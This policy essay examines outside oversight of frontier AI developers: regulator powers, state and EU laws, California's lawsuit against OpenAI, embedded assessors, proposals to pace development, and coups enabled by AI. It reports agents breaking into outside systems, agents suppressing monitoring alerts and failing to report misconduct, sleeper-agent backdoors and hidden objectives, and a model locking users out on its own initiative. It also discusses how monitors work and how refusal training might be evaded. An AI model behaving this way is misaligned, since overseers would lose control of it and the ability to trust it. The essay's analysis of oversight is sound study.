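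Outsiders can't check a company's decisions alone either. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's own safety process but not replace it, because the company's staff know its systems best. This is probably correct, though it is also a convenient view for AI companies to hold.

### From being told to saying no

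Outsiders can hold five powers over the release of the model that failed its biological weapons test. These powers are listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What it adds | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | A regulator receives a report on the tests | Leave out the failed test |
| To look | An inspector reads the raw results | Release the model anyway |
| To publish | Customers and journalists learn of the failure | Release the model and put up with the criticism |
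| To fine | The release costs more | Pay |
| To stop | The release needs an outsider's consent | Break the law |

The order is only rough, since bad publicity can cost a company more than a small fine. Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion would gain $1 billion by hiding the failed test and releasing the model early. A fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. A fine of 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion, would deter it if the chance of detection were above two-thirds.

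A fine can't undo a catastrophe, so the power to stop a company matters most for irreversible steps. But a regulator that can refuse a release also needs the power to inspect, because if it knows only what the company tells it, it is like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### What American states can do

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives no official the power to refuse permission for a training run or a release. Its strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers whose models exceed its computing threshold and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Developers' incident reports and their summaries of the risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials may know of a danger that the public does not.

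The legislature had passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required yearly outside audits, and let the Attorney General ask a court to intervene. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

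Illinois's SB 315 adds audits that begin in 2028. An auditor who compares a company's framework with its logs can catch an omission that a regulator would miss by reading only the company's own report. But the audits may start too late. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports Pachocki's warning that AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in an early version, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that developers of certified models gain a defence against some lawsuits. Developers would choose their own certifier, though, so a developer refused by one could apply to others until one approved its model. A rule that every certifier must see earlier refusals would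 help prevent this.

### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act gives outsiders much more power. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it, so the Commission may hear about a large training run before it ends. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, ask for the source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

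The Commission can also keep a dangerous model off the European market by requiring its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. The Commission therefore has no clear power to halt a training run in San Francisco or to stop the developer's staff from using the resulting model.

The European Code of Practice adds detail for developers that sign it. They promise to send a first report within two days if a model may have seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. They also promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. The second exception is reasonable while qualified evaluators are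 scarce, but it gives developers little reason to help train more. Meta declined to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act.

| Law or proposal | Strongest power it gives outsiders | Can they block a training run? | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | To fine | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | To fine | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | To look, through audits from 2028 | Not through the audits | Not through the audits |
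| California SB 813 (early version) | To certify, if the developer applies | No | No |
| California AB 1405 | To register auditors | No | No |
| EU AI Act | To stop sales in Europe | No clear power | Yes, in the EU |

The American entries leave out the courts, which can use much older laws to order a company to stop harmful conduct. California has asked a court for such an order.

### California's case against OpenAI

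On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also calls the testing a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, and argues that the danger outweighs the social value of testing unsafely. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 others whom the state may name later, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

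Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI, which told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website could count as one incident, and so could the break-in, so the figure doesn't mean 80 confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK points out.

The state also alleges that OpenAI knew the models it was testing were dangerous. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test these models in a flawed environment. To prove this, the state would need to show what OpenAI's staff knew before July, so the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue is likely to matter a great deal.

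The complaint does allege that OpenAI kept information from an overseer, the state. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, besides the accusation about the subpoenas, the complaint says nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026), a weak source, adds that the state considers 80 incidents more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly.

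These accusations need different evidence. A company that tells the state about an incident but not the public hasn't concealed it from the state. A limited answer to a subpoena may result from a lawful dispute about what the subpoena covers. The best evidence of concealment would be a document that the subpoena clearly covered and someone at OpenAI knowingly withheld.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had worked extensively and transparently on the problem since July, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the claims.

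California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, make it give up any profits from unlawful conduct, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled consumer as a separate violation. If a million consumers were misled, each defendant could be fined up to $2.5 billion.

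An injunction could matter more than the money, because SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a stop. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests, or to suspend any it can't isolate. But the state sued four months after the break-in and still has to persuade the court. A lawsuit is far too slow to prevent a particular release unless the state learns about the release early and a judge grants a temporary order.

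The lawsuit may also lead other companies to count their incidents less carefully, because part of the state's evidence is what OpenAI reported about itself, including a disclosure in October that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. Levitt and Snyder's employer had the same problem getting employees to report bad news. Aviation regulators partly solved it by waiving penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report promptly. A state could similarly promise lower penalties for incidents that companies report promptly and much higher ones for incidents it discovers itself. It shouldn't promise complete immunity, because a company could then repeatedly endanger the public without penalty as long as it reported each incident.

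Other states also want information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the state had joined a group of attorneys general with questions about the breach. A company that is not candid with one attorney general runs a greater risk when several can compare its answers.

### Assessors inside the company

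Regulators usually see what a company sends them, but an assessor embedded in the company can notice what it left out. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

AI companies had already tried weaker forms of outside review. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, usually shortly before release. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more non-public information and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

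From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. The researchers could read internal code, but had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary, and the researchers couldn't decide on their own to disclose what it had removed, so readers can't tell whether anything important was left out.

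On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training data, records of flagged behaviour, authorised staff | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
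| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Versions of the model from that run, samples of its outputs, monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential material |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, safety case documents, approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
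| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, without further detail | Some findings, though its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are better than the summer pilot's in one respect, because Apollo may explain how any deletions affect its conclusions. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. That rule is hard to enforce, because a company can usually find a security reason to withhold an embarrassing file. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that Apollo wants the same access as an employee, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide.

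Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. The published terms also give Transluce some contact with approved researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but OpenAI itself acknowledges in its announcement that METR's task is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work.

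Which areas assessors examine matters more than how many documents they see. Suppose a company has 20 areas of work and a serious problem in one of them. Assessors who pick four areas at random have a 20% chance of including the one with the problem. If the company knows where the problem is and picks the four areas itself, the chance may be zero, even if the assessors see every document in those areas. OpenAI may have chosen its four subjects because they are the most important, and subversion by models is certainly important, but thezvi points out that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Letting assessors pick one extra subject without notice would solve much of this problem.

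Payment is another possible source of influence. METR says it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Under earlier terms for outside testers, OpenAI paid some of them or subsidised their computing, but never made payment depend on a favourable result, according to a summary by Stan Ventures, a marketing firm. It is less clear who pays Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for the new assessments. An assessor can report each finding honestly and still hesitate to offend a company whose permission it needs for the next assessment. Even METR has that reason for caution, since its research depends on access. A fund that all developers pay into, with an outside body choosing the assessors, would make assessors less dependent on the companies they assess.

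Outsiders with access to a company can still produce information that it would be unlikely to volunteer in such detail. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic, then estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Legislators can use such an estimate when deciding how urgent a law is.

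But none of the announced agreements gives an assessor a veto. If Apollo concluded that OpenAI's models had tried to undermine their safeguards, it could write a report, and OpenAI could release the next model before the report came out. Apollo's assessment lasts four months, which is longer than the roughly 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cite as the gap between major AI models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could prevent this by refusing to consider a release until it has the assessors' findings. Late findings would then delay a release, so the assessors would need a deadline and enough staff to meet it.

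### The White House Accord

ITPro reports that OpenAI presents the four assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mint describes a four-layer oversight framework that relies mainly on self-regulation. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

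Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that broke its word by dismissing its auditor wouldn't owe a fine, and the accord gives no official the power to stop a training run. A written promise can still have legal effects if a company repeats it to customers while breaking it. California already alleges in its suit that OpenAI's public promises about safety are deceptive. Unfortunately, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less, so regulators shouldn't use companies' own promises as the standard.

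### Waiting between generations

An assessor or a state court mostly affects one company at a time, but a catastrophe could come from any company. An outside veto over all of them can therefore help even if each one is careful. In the earlier example, five companies each held a sound majority vote, and there was a 15% chance that at least one would approve a harmful step. If a single outside body also had to consent, and it judged independently and as accurately as one company's committee, the chance would fall to about 0.5%.

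Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something close to this on 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He doesn't want to stop AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but thinks companies should slow down enough to keep it safe. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out what he wants the law to require of companies at or near the frontier. They would have to

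- assess risks before they train a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and publish serious incidents
- submit to tests and audits by the government or by outsiders it licenses
- admit independent evaluators with access close to an employee's
- wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation
- meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's abilities.

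Authorities could block training, internal use or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk or didn't meet the standards. This power would fill the gap in the training column of the table above.

The waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. Suppose a company takes 120 days to develop each model with the help of the previous one. A 60-day wait would cut its pace from three generations a year to two. If AI later shortened development to 30 days, and then to almost nothing, the company could complete only about six generations a year. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to study a model before its successor depends on it, which would limit what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt.

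Anthropic is trialling a 14-day wait during which it may use a new frontier model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while continuing smaller experiments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The essay accepts that the delay is probably real, because Anthropic mentioned it in October in its stock-market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Investors are also an outside check, but they mostly care about different dangers.

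### OpenAI's shared thresholds

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers could pass each threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can monitor what a model is doing. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve.

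OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1/2 in one case and 1/8 in another, the geometric mean of the two is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, so a developer can measure it throughout training. But it is difficult to compare across companies because their models may split text differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4, while another treats the word as a single piece and gives it 1/16. Both predict the word equally well, yet their perplexities are 4 and 16. Regulators could correct for this by scoring every model per character on the same hidden text.

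A harder problem is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, a limitation Pachocki acknowledges, according to TechCrunch. A company could therefore stay on the permitted side of a threshold while its model became much more capable. OpenAI suggests using other evaluations alongside perplexity, and any limit would have to rely mainly on those.

### Why companies might want a common limit

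OpenAI says its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Suppose two companies would each gain 6 if both waited for better monitoring, and 4 if both pressed on. If only one pressed on, it would gain 8 and the other 1. Each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4. An expected penalty of more than 3 for pressing on would make waiting the better choice, whatever the other company did. If the chance of detection were one half, the actual penalty would have to exceed 6.

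This is a much better argument for a common limit than for a voluntary pause. While Anthropic delayed its next model, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. A company could instead promise to slow down only if all its rivals do. That protects it from falling behind, but a single refusal frees every company from slowing down. Tech Trenches criticises an earlier pledge by Anthropic for this.

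Amodei concludes that only a law can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI does not specify in its proposal who would enforce the thresholds. Without an enforcer, the two companies in the example still gain by continuing, and each may learn from a shared standard only how much the other has agreed to hold back.

### Antitrust, China and the leaders' advantage

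American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a private promise to delay better products could be such an agreement. A safety motive is not enough to excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. This strictness is justified because companies can also use coordination to slow safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without a trial.

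Agreements to share test methods pose less difficulty than an agreement to stop training. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. But the simplest solution is for Congress to set the limit, since companies that obey a law don't need to agree with one another. That is an argument for Amodei's approach over a private version of OpenAI's.

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If a company built three generations in a year, three 60-day waits would add up to about six months, which is the entire lead at the low end of that range. The company would lose less time than that, because it could keep working with its older models during each wait and would spend some of the time protecting its weights, whose theft would immediately give a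 rival the lead. But those reasons alone don't answer the objection. A law could let officials shorten the wait if a foreign developer were about to overtake, though every company would then have a reason to report that one was.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Amodei from the other side. Anthropic hopes that its good practices will spread to its rivals, but by competing at the frontier it also encourages them to race, and thezvi considers even its best practices woefully inadequate. If that is right, a law modelled on what Anthropic already does would be too weak. Amodei describes his principles as a minimum and wants states to remain free to go further in many areas.

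The companies asking for these rules also lead the industry, so the rules might protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues in the Freedom Bunker article that firms with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else. Limiting the law to the most advanced developers spares small firms, but a challenger would face the full cost just as it began to threaten the leaders. Public funding for the required tests would reduce that cost. Applying the waiting period only to models that advance the frontier would also help challengers catch up, because the leaders would have to wait longest.

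Le Pogam's other objection is that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI and nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. A regulator with a veto can misjudge a step, favour a friend or block a useful model. Amodei does propose that officials follow clear procedures. Those procedures should at least require the regulator to give written reasons, end any order it doesn't renew, and allow a quick appeal to a court. A company that appeals should have to keep the model on hold until the court decides, because it can still release the model later if it wins, whereas released weights can't be recalled if it loses.

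## What changes when AI systems do the work colleagues once did?

A faction usually needs help, and anyone it asks can refuse or tell somebody. This older check needs no written rule, unlike a regulator's power to refuse a release, which lawmakers have to write down, or a safety board's powers, which the company has to. An executive who wants to release a model without the board's consent needs engineers to prepare it, other staff to connect it to customers, and somebody to fix it when it breaks. If AI systems did that work, the executive might need only a handful of people.

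### A secret among fifty people

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden decision stays silent with probability 0.95, whatever the others do. If n people know, the decision stays hidden with probability 0.95^n.

| People who know | Secret holds if each is 95% likely to stay silent | Secret holds if each is 99% likely to stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
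| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 500 | Almost never | 0.7% |

If each person who knows is 95% likely to keep quiet, the team with the failed test would still hide it when six people know. With seven, the chance that somebody talks rises above the 28% break-even point, and the team does better to ask the board.

Real factions can do better than the middle column suggests. They choose people they trust, and a single pressure can silence everyone at once, as OpenAI's exit agreements may have done. They can also divide the work so that few people understand it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. The project was kept secret from most of Congress, but not from the Soviet Union, which had spies among the scientists.

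A helper can also refuse without telling anyone. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite KGB troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. OpenAI's employees had similar power in November 2023, when their threat to leave helped reverse the board's dismissal of Sam Altman. The board was an oversight body, so this power doesn't always support oversight. But if AI systems had been able to do the employees' work, whoever controlled those systems could have ignored the threat.

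### Three ways to need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, describe this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They mainly discuss people who might seize control of a country, such as the head of an AI project, a head of state or a military commander. Seizing a country is far more ambitious than skipping a safety review, but both become easier when the people in charge need fewer helpers. The argument concerns future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

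One risk factor is a workforce of AI systems loyal only to an institution's leaders. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. He could replace them with AI systems that obey him alone. Companies already use AI agents to carry out long tasks on instruction, but nobody has shown that they could run a company or an army without people.

A second risk is hidden loyalties. Someone who helps to train a model could make it secretly serve one person while it appears to serve everyone. If that model then helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Experiments have shown that parts of this are possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour.

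In a later experiment, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only question the model, without access to its weights or training data. The hidden goal, pleasing the software that scored the model's answers, was much simpler than loyalty to a person, and no public evidence shows that anyone has given a commercial model a secret loyalty. But the result suggests that an outside assessor who is only allowed to question a finished model would probably miss one.

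The third risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people could use a very capable model for planning or hacking before anyone else had a comparable one. If AI systems speed up AI research, the gap between those people and everyone else could grow quickly. Companies have exclusive access to their models for a time. According to OpenAI, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that existed only inside the company. However, there is no known case of a few people at a company keeping a stronger model from their colleagues.

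Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe a similar danger in their 2025 report on internal deployment. A small group inside a company could use its unreleased AI systems to gather power without anyone outside noticing.

### What the two reports recommend

Davidson and colleagues want developers to prohibit their models from helping with coups, and to train research models to refuse any request to bypass security or plant a hidden loyalty. Several independent groups would test whether the models followed these rules. Auditors would check models, training data and training code for hidden loyalties, and security measures would have to stop senior executives as well as thieves from getting around them. Developers would also share information about their models' capabilities and their own use of computing power.

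They also recommend that several independent groups have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has sole access. A safety board could use the same model as the project team to check the team's work. This conflicts to some extent with protecting dangerous models, because each additional group with access could leak them. Giving the board's analysts supervised use of a model on the company's own computers would be much safer than giving them a copy of its weights.

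Governments would require these measures, hire enough experts to supervise AI companies, and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

Stix and colleagues recommend that each company have a team to monitor how its staff use internal models and an oversight board to supervise that use. Few legal duties apply to internal use, and the board would partly make up for that, but it would depend on the team for information. If executives who wanted to misuse a model also ran the team, the board might never learn of the misuse.

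### How much research AI systems do now

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by the company's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of a task under close direction. It does not yet work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

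To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to grade that product, and it has reasons to prefer a high figure, which impresses investors and supports its call for regulation. An outside assessor could check the result without much work by re-rating a few hundred of the tasks, chosen at random.

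OpenAI's progress is harder to express as a share. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also reported in September on its efforts to automate research. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own measurements too, and they can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%.

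These figures don't show that a faction could do without colleagues today. Somebody still supervises the work, but one supervisor may be able to direct many agents. The Decoder describes a scenario in which Anthropic expects companies of 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is on this path, but the numbers are a forecast. At the lower ratio, where one person does the work of 100, a project that once needed 500 people would need five, and the chance of keeping it secret would rise from almost nothing to 77%.

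### Agents that do not report

An AI agent doing a project team's work may come across a failed test, a missing approval or another agent's misconduct, just as an engineer would. Overseers who have relied on engineers to report such problems therefore need to know whether agents will report them too.

The best evidence comes from the Hugging Face break-in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found no agent that tried to alert a person to the misconduct, and only three to six whose written reasoning raised the possibility. METR left much of the analysis to AI systems that it calls often unreliable, so it may have missed some cases. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes otherwise. The finding covers agents' failure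 to report one another in one incident at one company, and doesn't show how an agent would respond to an improper order from a manager.

AI models can report people for wrongdoing, at least in tests. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, when given evidence of serious wrongdoing and told to act boldly, sometimes locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police. A model that does this on incomplete evidence could ruin an innocent person. But the tests show that models don't inherently stay silent about wrongdoing, and that their instructions and the options open to them may strongly affect whether they report it.

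Secrets may also be easier to keep when AI agents do the work, because copies of one model may all respond to the same situation in nearly the same way. If 1,000 people each had an independent 5% chance of reporting a secret, it would almost certainly come out. But if there is a 5% chance that a model is the kind that reports such things, the chance that any of its 1,000 copies reports the secret is still only about 5%. Using models from several developers would make the responses somewhat more independent, although those models might have learned similar habits from similar data.

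### Records, refusals and reports

Relying on AI also puts a faction at risk of exposure. Two managers can plan something in a corridor and leave no trace, but they have to instruct an agent through a computer system, which can record what they write. A company can also watch agents more closely than any manager could watch the same number of human employees. Anthropic says about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. A monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Mint. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that month, so the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 or more.

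People see very little of this directly. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person. The monitors mainly check for agents that misbehave, so they may miss one that faithfully carries out an executive's improper order. To catch that, the monitor needs data on which decisions the rules reserve for the board and whether the board has approved them. If the agents' software could read a register of these decisions, an agent could refuse to start a release that had no matching approval.

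Developers can train models to refuse unauthorised orders, which would partly restore the check that human helpers provided. A faction might try to get round this by using a version of the model without safeguards, retraining the model, or dividing the job into pieces so small that no agent recognised what it was helping to do. The training therefore works best with access locks that the faction doesn't control. Nobody has published a realistic test, so it is unknown how well the training would withstand a determined group of senior engineers.

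Companies could also give agents a private way to alert the oversight body without going through the manager who gave the order. But false alarms would be a serious problem. If agents made a billion decisions a month, one mistaken alert per million decisions would produce 1,000 a month, about five times as many cases as Anthropic's staff now review. Another AI system could sort the alerts, but a copy of the same model might dismiss the cases that the first copy failed to understand.

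### The need for computers and people

A faction whose workers are AI systems needs chips to run them. A large training run would be difficult to keep secret because it would occupy many of the company's computers for weeks, and somebody else would probably want them. Agents are easier to hide because a faction might need only a small share of them. If it used 300 of 30,000 agents, and each needed about the same computing power, it would take only 1% of the power used by all the agents, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation. Auditors should therefore ask what each group of agents is for, even when the computing bill looks normal.

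The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produces more code. The company compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a task that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole task can get. If review takes 20 days of a 100-day project, an AI system that did everything else instantly would make the project only five times faster.

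A reviewer who slows a project down may also notice a problem and tell the safety board. Companies have a strong commercial reason to automate her job next, and they can easily measure the saving, but their budgets won't show the loss of a possible witness. A company should need its safety board's agreement before replacing human reviewers on work that could lead to a reserved decision, and the board should keep at least one person outside the project team reading that work.
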